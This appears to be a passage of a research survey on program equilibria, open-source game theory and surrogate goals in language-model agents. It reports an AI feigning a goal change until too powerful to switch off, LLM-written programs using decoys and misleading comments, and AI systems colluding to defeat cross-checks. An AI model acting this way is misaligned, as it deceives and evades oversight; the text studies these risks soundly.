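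Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can sometimes rule out certain decisions, and that watching the AI in several environments helps. But if the AI learns only that something has changed, not how, no record of past behaviour rules out any decision. If the AI's real goal differs from the one the observer sees, and the observer can assume nothing about how the two are related, the AI's behaviour gives no information about what it will do in the new environment. A known correlation between the two goals makes some inference possible again.

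This makes the third condition hard to meet, at least when Alice can only observe the AI's behaviour. People would most want to know what the AI will do in a new environment, where it is too powerful to switch off, and they would be trying to find out whether the goal it displays is its real one. An AI that was only pretending to have changed could behave perfectly until it had that power. It is hard to see how watching it could make people 100 times as likely to trust a genuine edit as a fake one.

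Anyone who wants to know an AI's goal would do better to inspect the AI itself. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs could show one another their code, or submit it to a program that reveals only their utility functions. This would be easiest for an AI with an explicit utility function. Hadfield and Koh point out that today's agents run on neural networks with hundreds of billions of parameters, and that their makers can't be sure what the agents are optimising.

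### Keeping the goal and proving the policy

An agent that uses UDT could keep its promise to Alice without editing itself. If she can predict whether it will keep the promise, a policy of keeping it is worth 7 tonnes by the agent's prior, and a policy of breaking it is worth nothing. So the agent keeps its promise after she has helped, although it still cares only about paperclips. Bostrom makes a similar point about agents that use evidential decision theory. Such an agent might adopt an altruistic goal because this would be evidence that similar agents elsewhere had done the same, but it could get an equivalent result by always acting as if it had that goal.

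Keeping the old goal also protects the agent from the chain that led to U3. The agent would judge the third AI's demand by the number of paperclips, as it judges everything else, so it wouldn't need a special clause to stop it from turning against paperclips.

But Alice has more to check with the UDT agent. For the edited AI, she has to find the penalty for breaking promises and make sure that nothing will remove it. The UDT agent has no such penalty. It pays only if its prior implies that its policy affects her decision enough, which again means that p must be more than 10/7 of q. So she has to know both that it uses UDT and what it believes about her. If it thinks she is only guessing, it will cheat her, whereas the edited AI will pay her anyway.

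A UDT agent may still have reason to rewrite its goal if other agents care about the goal itself, and not only about what the agent will do. The proof that a UDT agent never strictly prefers to modify itself assumes that payoffs depend on its effective behaviour. But Alice might refuse to deal with anything that values paperclips above people, however reliably it pays. A UDT agent that wanted her help would then have the same reason as any other agent to change its goal.

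## Programs that read each other's source code

Alice could have trusted the paperclip maximiser more easily if it had used a short program that she could read to carry out its side of the bargain. Game theorists study this arrangement using a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who will never meet again each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Two causal decision theorists would defect and get 1 each.

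In the program version, each player submits a computer program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input, then cooperates or defects on its owner's behalf. Submitting a program binds the owner, as the ropes bound Ulysses, because she can't step in after the exchange. The other player's program acts as the predictor. Even a causal decision theorist has good reason to bind herself this way, because the code she submits affects what the other program does. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz used the name "program equilibrium" for a set of programs in which no player can gain by being the only one to switch.

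### Matching the code exactly

The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's code with its own, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and traces it to work by Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard in the 1980s.

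Tennenholtz used the same trick to prove a more general result. Programs can sustain any average payoffs players could produce by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others were trying to hurt it. In this game that minimum is 1. Suppose the first player's program always cooperates and the second's cooperates 60% of the time, provided the other program's code exactly matches the code specified. The first player then averages 1.2 and the second 2.4. This is an equilibrium, because the first player would get only 1 by submitting anything else. Readable code makes cooperation possible without settling how to divide the gains. If each player submits a program that cooperates only on terms that give that player 2.4, both get 1, much like the two sides who each bound themselves to demand 80 units out of 100.

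CliqueBot fails as soon as someone renames a variable or adds a comment. If two groups of programmers implemented the same idea in different code, their programs would defect against each other. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to work out in advance which ones belong on it.

### Cooperating because of a proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could work this out itself. Their FairBot, which Vladimir Slepnev had studied in an unpublished draft, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

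It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet, since each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, settles the matter. It applies to any statement P for which the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", and it implies that the system can then prove P itself. The argument for cooperation has four steps:

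1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If P is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates. Both will then cooperate, so P will be true.
3. Step 2 uses only facts about FairBot's code, so the proof system can carry it out too. The system therefore proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

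The proof of Löb's theorem is short, though the theorem seems to produce a proof from nothing. Logicians can construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. The system can then prove both "if S is provable, then P" and "S is provable", so it can prove P. By the theorem's assumption, P is then true. This shows that if S is provable, then P, which is equivalent to S. So the system has proved S, and P follows.

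CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. It looks more generous than FairBot, but the same reasoning shows that two CupodBots defect against each other. If there is a proof that they defect, each will find it and defect, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. Two FairBots cooperate because they search for a proof of cooperation instead.

No real program can search through every possible proof. In 2019 Andrew Critch showed that a version of FairBot that stops searching beyond a certain proof length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. Two versions can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, since the argument depends only on what the code does.

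Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot cooperates and gets 2 when it could safely have taken 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects before it cooperates. They defend exploiting unconditional cooperators by comparing them to a cold virus. The virus could in principle mutate and put its host in hospital, and it "cooperates" by not doing so, but nobody thinks the host should repay it by infecting friends.

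No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because for any program someone can write an opponent that defects against that program alone. Proof-based programs also struggle with opponents that are hard to analyse. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network's output.

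### Simulating the opponent

A program can avoid proofs by running its opponent's code and copying whatever it does. But if two programs both do this, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and they never finish. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed having the program cooperate outright with a small probability ε and simulate its opponent the rest of the time. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright. Each earlier program in the chain then copies that cooperation, so both programs always cooperate. If ε is 0.1, the chain averages ten programs.

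The outright cooperation is an opening for cheats. A program that always defects gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. Cooperating gets it 2, so cheating pays only if ε is above one half. The following table gives the average payoff of each program against four opponents, with ε at 0.1:

| Program | Identical copy | Reworded copy | Always cooperates | Always defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
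| CliqueBot | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Simulator | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 |

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that FairBots and simulators cooperate with each other. They would be of little use if each cooperated only with its own type. FairBot can prove that the simulator will copy it, so Löb's theorem applies as before. PrudentBot needs a small change, because the simulator occasionally cooperates with a program that always defects, and a strict PrudentBot would therefore defect against it. PrudentBot cooperates with the simulator if it accepts a proof that the simulator would *probably* defect against such a program. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the others.

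Simulation is harder with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.9, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the process may never end. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, avoids this, but can leave a program unable to tell whom to punish. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, each player gets 6 if all three cooperate. The second or third player can get 11 by defecting, and this falls below 6 only if the first player fines the defector and the remaining player defects in return. If the first player's program simulates only the second player and sees it defect, the program can't tell whether the second player defected first or is punishing the third.

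Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. Each program can then simulate all the others and still be sure of finishing. They prove that such programs can sustain nearly all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's result, but that simulation-based programs without shared random numbers cannot sustain all of them.

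### Language models write the programs

For a long time, programs that analysed each other's code did badly in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which the top three entries ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models can now write and read such programs. An opponent could learn very little from a language model's parameters, so Lin and colleagues had models express their strategies as code.

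In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could understand other people's strategies. They gave twelve models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% of the time when they had replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models were less accurate on programs that made random choices. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do better.

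The researchers then had copies of one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. A match lasted ten rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in place of 3, 2, 1 and 0. After each match, each player saw the other's code and wrote a new program, for ten matches in all. The researchers told some players simply to maximise their score, others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and a third group to mislead their opponents where it helped. They repeated every pairing ten times. They also ran the pairings with the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take a coin that gives them one point and takes two from the other player.

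Another model, GPT-4o, judged what each program was meant to do. The players allowed to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly used feints, which are programs designed mainly to mislead. In one Coin Game match, such a player planned to look one move ahead and hide this from its opponent. Its instructions were to include a decoy function and a comment describing the code as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". However, the deceptive players did not do much better than their opponents, and both they and the plain score-maximisers exploited the cooperative players only moderately.

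In a separate test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperated with similar code, a looser version of CliqueBot. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated on 85.5% of moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they did so again 305 times out of 306. But the instructions had suggested starting cooperatively and falling back on tit-for-tat (copying the opponent's last move), so the result shows more about the model's ability to write such programs than about its willingness to cooperate.

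It is also hard to tell how much of the cooperation in these experiments came from reading code. In a repeated game, a player can punish defection in the next round without reading the opponent's code. The programs used their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit-for-tat. The binding was also weak, since each program bound its author for only one match.

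Readable code made cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game but didn't guarantee it. The researchers simulated a population in which types of player with above-average payoffs became more common, to see which would prosper in the long run. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative players and of deceptive players were both stable. In the Coin Game, plain score-maximisers always took over.

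### Strategies in plain English

Glass argues that if a language model will interpret the code anyway, players might as well describe their strategies in ordinary language. In his game, a dictator either splits a sum of money equally with a recipient or keeps it all. The recipient can't respond, but each player is the dictator in some rounds and the recipient in others, and every dictator can read the recipient's strategy before choosing. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' descriptions and decided what the dictator's strategy required.

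In a dictator-game tournament of nine strategies, the winner was Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it. Eight of the nine dictators shared with Mirror, counting its own copy. Only five shared with Generous, which always shares, and only Generous shared with Selfish, which never shares. A dictator gets nothing back from the recipient it shares with, so sharing benefits it only through how other dictators respond when they read its strategy.

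Glass assumes that each extra dollar matters less the more a player already has. If the sum is 60, receiving a share is then worth about five times what giving one costs. Mirror scores about 59 on this scale, Generous 48 and Selfish 40. If the money were counted at face value and the decisions stayed the same, Selfish would beat Mirror by 570 to 540. Cooperation coalition, the most selective of the conditional strategies, would lead with 660. It refuses to share with defectors or with anyone who shares with them, including Generous. Conditional sharing therefore succeeds with or without Glass's assumption, but Mirror's success depends on it.

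Two Mirrors pose the same problem as two FairBots. They could consistently both share or both keep the money, and their instructions don't settle which. Claude, the judge, decided that they would share. Using a judge lets strategies with different wording cooperate without formal logic, but it also binds players to the judge's interpretation of their words. Glass had two other models judge the same strategies to see whether the results depended on the judge.

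### Transparency and collusion

Cooperation between AI systems isn't always good for other people. Some safety methods have one AI check another's work, and the check is worthless if the two cover for each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) treats mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as a model of this kind of collusion. A "program" in the paper is any commitment device that the other side can inspect, such as software, a model's weights or a company's bylaws.

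Part of their work makes the theory of proof-based programs more rigorous. They specify an exact proof system, settle an open question about what happens when a FairBot with limited proof length plays against CupodBot, and verify their results in the proof-checking language Lean.

They also study programs that have only partial information about each other. For example, one AI might be able to question another without seeing its weights, or might know only which company made it. In their model, each program receives a set of probabilities for which program it is facing. These range from identifying the opponent exactly to revealing nothing, which brings back the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In their experiments, greater transparency increased both how much cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and how much emerged when successful programs spread.

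Suppose a program cooperates when it judges its opponent to be of its own kind, and its judgment is right with probability a. When two such programs meet, each gets an average payoff of 1 + a. A defector facing one of them averages 3 − 2a, so defecting is better when a is below two-thirds. Someone who wanted to prevent collusion could try to keep agents from recognizing each other this accurately, but that would also prevent cooperation that people wanted.

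### Similarity without source code

Two AI systems may be able to cooperate without reading any code if they know that they think alike. If an agent expects the other to make the same choice as itself, its own cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate too. This evidential reasoning doesn't bind either agent. If an evidential decision theorist learns that the other player has already cooperated, her own choice is no longer evidence about the other's, so she defects and gets 3. A player who has submitted FairBot can't switch to defecting at that point, even if she wants to.

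Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether language models reason in this way. They used the same payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and told nine models how similar the other agent's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100%. They collected ten answers per model at each level. When they said nothing about similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

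Six models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity (70% of the time) and never at 100%. In one answer at 100%, it reasoned that two identical thinkers would both see that defecting was the better choice and so both defect. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

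Many of the models' written explanations contained the same calculation. Let s be the chance that the other agent makes the same choice, and suppose it otherwise defects. Then

cooperate: 2s

defect: 1

so cooperating is better if s is above 50%. A few models assumed instead that an agent that didn't make the same choice would make the opposite one, which raises the threshold to 75%. When Kundu and colleagues increased the benefit of cooperation so that the threshold fell to 20% or 10%, three of the five models they tested switched to cooperating much earlier. This is good evidence that those models were calculating and not just responding to a friendly word.

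Other results are less reassuring. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high similarity scores even when the prompt explained that the scores came from random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly disregarded the random scores, but at a score of 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. When the prompt described the agents as a certain percentage "different" instead of "similar", Claude always defected and Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference. Someone could exploit such models by inventing a similarity score.

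The researchers also measured how similar five of the models really were by comparing their answers on existing tests, then had the models play each other using these similarity scores. On a set of very hard academic questions, the models often disagreed, so they defected and averaged 1.02. When the models instead judged similarity for themselves after reading each other's answers and explanations, they averaged 1.62 on the same questions. They had rated each other as much more alike than their answers were.

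### What the Newcomb-like questions measure

One of these tests was a dataset of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and others built it to find out whether models lean towards causal or evidential decision theory. Some of the questions are directly about reasoning from similarity. According to Kundu and colleagues, the dataset's creators first found that more capable models tend to favour evidential decision theory, and Anthropic found the same trend in 2026 when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

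This dataset concerns the reasoning that leads to cooperation, but two models that both favour causal decision theory could agree on every question and then defect against each other. An agent therefore needs to know which theory the other favours as well as how often they agree. When Kundu and colleagues based the similarity score on agreement in this dataset, the models averaged 1.43, less than the 1.73 they averaged with a set of moral dilemmas.

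If the trend towards evidential decision theory continues, future models may cooperate with their copies more readily. But they wouldn't necessarily keep their promises to Parfit's driver or leave the $1,000 in the glass box, because an evidential decision theorist does neither.

### Agents that predict themselves

A similarity score reduces everything two agents have in common to one number. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an idealised agent that works out for itself how much its choices reveal about others. Standard theories of learning agents treat the agent as separate from the world it predicts. This agent is "embedded", meaning that it considers hypotheses about whole universes that include itself and predicts its own actions along with everything else.

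Because the same hypothesis covers the agent and everyone around it, learning about one can change its predictions about the others. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that its opponent runs the same algorithm and makes the same choice, and a 40% chance that its opponent always defects. If the agent's own choice doesn't change these odds, cooperating is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and defecting is worth 1, so it cooperates without needing to be given a similarity score.

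The agent starts by giving more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe in which two agents run the same program has a shorter description than one in which they run unrelated programs, because the program needs to be included only once. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an agent always begins with some expectation that its own behaviour is informative about its surroundings. On this account, reasoning from similarity follows from a general preference for simple explanations.

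Meulemans and colleagues also prove that in repeated interaction these agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each does what is best given its beliefs about the others and about how their behaviour relates to its own. The proof requires each agent to give the true universe some probability from the start. This is difficult to arrange when the universe contains other agents that are predicting that agent, and they manage it only with a mathematical device that no computer could run. They see a resemblance between these agents and current language models, which also learn to predict both their observations and their actions, but the theorems don't apply directly to those models.

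These agents can cooperate with their copies without binding themselves. But they update on everything they observe, so in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes they would presumably take both boxes after seeing the million dollars, and would pay beforehand for a device to stop them from doing so.

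## Surrogate goals in language models

An agent whose code or goals others can read is easier to cooperate with, but it is also easier to threaten, because a blackmailer can see what would hurt it. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that the owner gives the agent but does not personally care about, in the hope that anyone who can see the agent's goals will threaten that one instead of the owner's real interests. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 post.

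*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Suppose Bob has already made his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on hostile advertising. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent will take this just as seriously. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 without harming Bob.

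Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000, while leaving the market would cost him $500 and earn Alice $300. Suppose also that the agent gives in to 70% of such threats and Alice carries out the rest.

| | Alice threatens to advertise | Alice threatens to burn money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob's expected loss | 0.7 × $500 + 0.3 × $1,000 = $650 | 0.7 × $500 = $350 |
| Alice's expected gain | 0.7 × $300 − 0.3 × $100 = $180 | 0.7 × $300 − 0.3 × $100 = $180 |

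Bob binds his agent by changing what it prefers, much as the paperclip maximiser could make itself hate green paperclips. Alice is the predictor because she chooses her threat by forecasting which ones the agent will give in to. So Bob wants the agent to have the new goal, and Alice to see that it does, before she chooses.

### Choosing the extra goal

In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, an agent that wants to stay alive also comes to care intensely that nobody makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres don't normally exist, so the goal won't distract the agent from its other aims. By contrast, an agent that hated people burning money for any reason might waste its owner's resources campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The agent could instead care about the spheres only when someone makes them to carry out a threat, but then it would have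 to tell threats from ordinary trade, which is hard.

The threatener might also threaten both goals at once. If the surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a single death threat would target both. Even with the sphere, someone who wanted to be more frightening could threaten to make the sphere and kill the agent too. Baumann suggests that the agent should mind larger spheres more, so that a threatener can raise the stakes just by threatening to make a bigger one.

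Baumann also thinks the new goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive. If the goal made threats less profitable, threateners might punish agents for adopting it by targeting their original goal. If it made threats more profitable, there would be more extortion.

This balance is hard to strike when threateners know things about their own costs that the target doesn't. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem mathematically. Suppose the hostile advertisements would win some of Bob's rivals $20 of extra business, so carrying out the threat would cost them $80, while others would lose $20 through damage to their reputations, so it would cost them $120. The first group will keep threatening to advertise, because burning $100 is more expensive. Bob could get them to threaten to burn money instead by having his agent take the burning of $79 as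 seriously as $100 of advertising. But a failed threat would then cost the second group $79 instead of $120, and some rivals who would have left Bob alone might start threatening him.

### Why the threatener need not object

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, which Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, define for people who leave a decision to delegates. Let Γ be the game the delegates would normally play and Γˢ the game their owners tell them to play instead. Write Π(Γ) for whatever outcome the delegates reach in Γ, and uᵢ for the utility function of owner i. Then Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if, for every owner,

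uᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(Γ)) with certainty

The owners don't need to know, or agree on, how the delegates would have played.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries want a desert that contains oil. Each can demand it or refrain, and each leaves the choice to a commission of experts. If only one country demands the desert, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, they get 1 each. If both do, their armies fight and each gets −3. They could avoid war by sending only their leaders. Conflicting demands would then be harmless, and each country would get 1. But a country without an army would be defenseless against a country with one, so by default both raise armies.

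The countries can do better by telling their commissions to send only leaders but to treat a clash between them as if it were worth −3. The commissions then face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands, but when both demand the desert, each country gets 1 instead of −3. If each commission made a demand a quarter of the time, for example, they would clash one time in 16, and the change would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. Each country's instruction has to apply only if the other gives a matching one, since otherwise one of them could send an army against a leader. Programs that can read each other's code can meet this condition.

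The argument assumes that delegates never choose an option if another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption could fail if delegates respond to how the options are described. A commission might be more willing to risk a leader than an army, even if its instructions assign the same number to both disasters.

Only Bob has to change anything for his surrogate goal to work. Alice has no reason to object, because the agent gives in as often as before and a failed threat costs her the same. An agent that refused all threats would leave her worse off, and she might respond by trying to commit herself first. Bob also doesn't have to work out what would be fair, or how likely Alice was to threaten him, as he would if he offered to pay her to leave him alone. The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda suggests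 giving the threatener a small reason to prefer the surrogate goal. For example, Bob's agent could treat burning $99 like spending $100 on advertising, which would save Alice a dollar whenever her threat failed.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends the theory to players who can also commit to pay each other or destroy their own money. In one version of Chicken, two drivers get −9 each if they both keep going and crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5, and if both swerve they get 3 each. The second driver could also concede, which would give the first driver 8 and the second 0, so the second driver would never choose it. By agreeing to use this outcome and share the proceeds, the drivers can replace every payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5. Each then gets −2 instead of −9 in a crash, and neither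 does worse in any outcome. Because the change rescales all the payoffs in the same way, neither driver has a new reason to be more or less aggressive. In randomly generated games, allowing payments made such improvements possible much more often than earlier methods did.

### Whether each side would accept

A side might still turn down a safe improvement if it feared that accepting would make the other side bargain harder. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines this problem using programs that can read each other. In its example, two AI assistants choose a time for their owners to meet. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the owners don't meet and get nothing. Each assistant may hold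 out for its owner's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way.

A program that renegotiates makes the same demand as before, but if the demands clash and the other program also renegotiates, it proposes a fallback, such as the third slot. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding this feature to its program never leaves a player worse off by its own expectations. The proof requires the player to be certain that nobody will punish renegotiation, meaning that if the two programs don't end up renegotiating, the other program responds just as it would have if this one lacked the feature.

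The players might still disagree about which fallback to use. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable fallbacks, which can depend on the other program, and a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap. Under a similar assumption about punishment, each player can count on at least the payoff from its least favourite efficient outcome. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1, which is what it would get by giving in completely. A player can safely offer fallbacks that give the other side no more than this, because the other side gains nothing by provoking a clash instead of conceding.

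These results require independent choices and readable programs. They also depend on the assumption about punishment, which may be false. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda points out that an agent might bargain by crude rules, such as pushing harder against anyone who uses fallbacks at all. It also reports that one of the published algorithms offers its fallback too freely, so others can exploit it, although this looks fixable.

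Surrogate goals might avoid some of these difficulties, because Alice could check what Bob's agent cares about without verifying what it would have demanded in other circumstances. But if she thinks the goal is a trick, she will threaten to advertise as before, and Bob will be no better protected. Baumann notes that an agent with a new goal has reason to hide it, since people who learn of the goal may threaten it. It is therefore easier to announce the change before making it, or to build the goal in from the start.

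Even if Alice believes in the goal, she may not bother to use it, since both threats are equally good for her. Bob could have his agent give in less often to threats of advertising. But if it gave in only 40% of the time and Alice hadn't noticed the surrogate goal, Bob's expected loss would rise from $650 to 0.4 × $500 + 0.6 × $1,000 = $800.

Once Alice threatens only to burn money, Bob will also be tempted to tell the agent always to refuse, since he would lose nothing if it did. Alice would foresee this and go back to advertising. So the agent that decides when to give in must really mind the money burning. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans*, therefore raises the possibility that an owner must adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments.

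The agent might want to interfere too. It now cares about burnt money, so it has a reason to protect that goal with a second surrogate goal, or to delete the goal so that nobody can use it to threaten the agent. Yudkowsky, who had a similar idea independently, thought this instability was fatal. Baumann thinks the owner could make the agent care about keeping its goals as they are. An agent using UDT wouldn't need a new goal, because it would take threats to burn money seriously if doing so best served its original goal.

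### Testing four methods

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether they could get language models to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. They had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios, which they corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its online directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn as much money as spreading the rumours would cost the company. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 baking pineapple pizzas.

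The models could only give in or refuse, and the researchers collected 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often the models gave in. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in, which would have made the test trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore added long instructions telling the models to yield to severe, credible threats and ignore silly ones, so the "default" behaviour they wanted to preserve came partly from their own instructions.

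The simplest of their four methods was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 69 of the scenarios, using answers to ordinary threats as the correct answers to the matching surrogate threats, and tested it on the other 32. Training it on its own earlier answers worked better than using answers from the more capable GPT-4.

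The third method called the model three times. The first call checked whether someone was threatening to burn money. If so, the second call rewrote the scenario with the matching ordinary threat. The third call answered the rewritten scenario, and its prompt included neither the original nor any mention of surrogate goals. The fourth method was the same, except that the researchers used 71 of the scenarios to fine-tune GPT-3.5 for the rewriting step.

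The separate calls matter because a model told that the threat is only to burn money may refuse to give in, reasoning correctly that this can't hurt its user. This is the usual conflict between an earlier plan and a later self that sees no point in carrying it out. Fine-tuning addresses it by changing the model's dispositions, while the three-step method leaves the model unchanged and withholds the fact that would make it depart from the plan.

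### Results

The main measure was the squared difference between how often a model gave in to surrogate threats under each method and how often it had originally given in to ordinary threats. With only 20 answers per scenario, these rates can differ by chance even if the model treats both threats the same way. If a model has a 50% chance of giving in to either threat, two sets of 20 answers will typically differ by about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtracted the amount they would expect from chance, so some of their estimates were below zero.

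Fine-tuning gave the closest match, followed closely by the three-step method, and the single prompt did much worse on every model. The single prompt also measurably changed how models responded to ordinary threats, but the other two methods didn't. Fine-tuning and the three-step method generally didn't make models give in to pointless threats more often, while the prompt had inconsistent effects.

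The comparison between the two best methods is weak, however. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, the model on which the three-step method worked poorly. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many of the threats that the researchers had usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios, perhaps because the rewriting step involves turning a harmless threat into a harmful one, which resembles the requests that developers train models to refuse.

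To look for side effects, the researchers created another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was threatening to burn it. Some were deliberately tricky, such as a bush fire "threatening" a house with cash inside. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The single prompt changed them by slightly more than 5 points when the models reasoned before answering and by more than 10 when they didn't. Fine-tuning had matched responses to threats best, but it caused unwanted changes of about 9 points in these scenarios.

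The single prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it didn't lower GPT-4's. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall because it had the fewest side effects.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, although the paper appeared in April 2026. Newer models might manage with a prompt alone, since they are better at following complicated instructions. They might also be better at noticing that a threat to burn money is harmless.

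The target of a real threat can also do more than give in or refuse. Bob could answer Alice's advertisements with his own, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. Her advertisements might also draw in a third company, which burning money wouldn't do. In the experiment, each surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart because the researchers designed every scenario around a matching pair.

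Every surrogate threat was already part of a scenario, so no real Alice had to discover the new goal, believe in it and choose to threaten it. The three-step method could be especially hard to make credible, because the language model on its own doesn't care about burnt money. Alice would have to inspect the program that makes the three calls and trust Bob not to switch it off after she had made her threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents manage to extract with each kind of threat.

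### Later tests

The Center on Long-Term Risk has since begun testing whether models are willing to make commitments that would unwisely rule out safe improvements, according to its summer update. It is also building a benchmark of how well models reason about the subject. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a workflow for finding clear mistakes of this kind. One example in the agenda is a model that rejects a safe improvement because it is confused about the other side's incentives. The agenda also reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even with a lot of background material.

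Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. The agenda describes a company that strictly forbids its AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The agenda proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any humans. But the AI would then have to judge for itself whether a change to its values was a surrogate goal, and a ban on unapproved changes exists because developers don't yet trust the AI to make such judgments.
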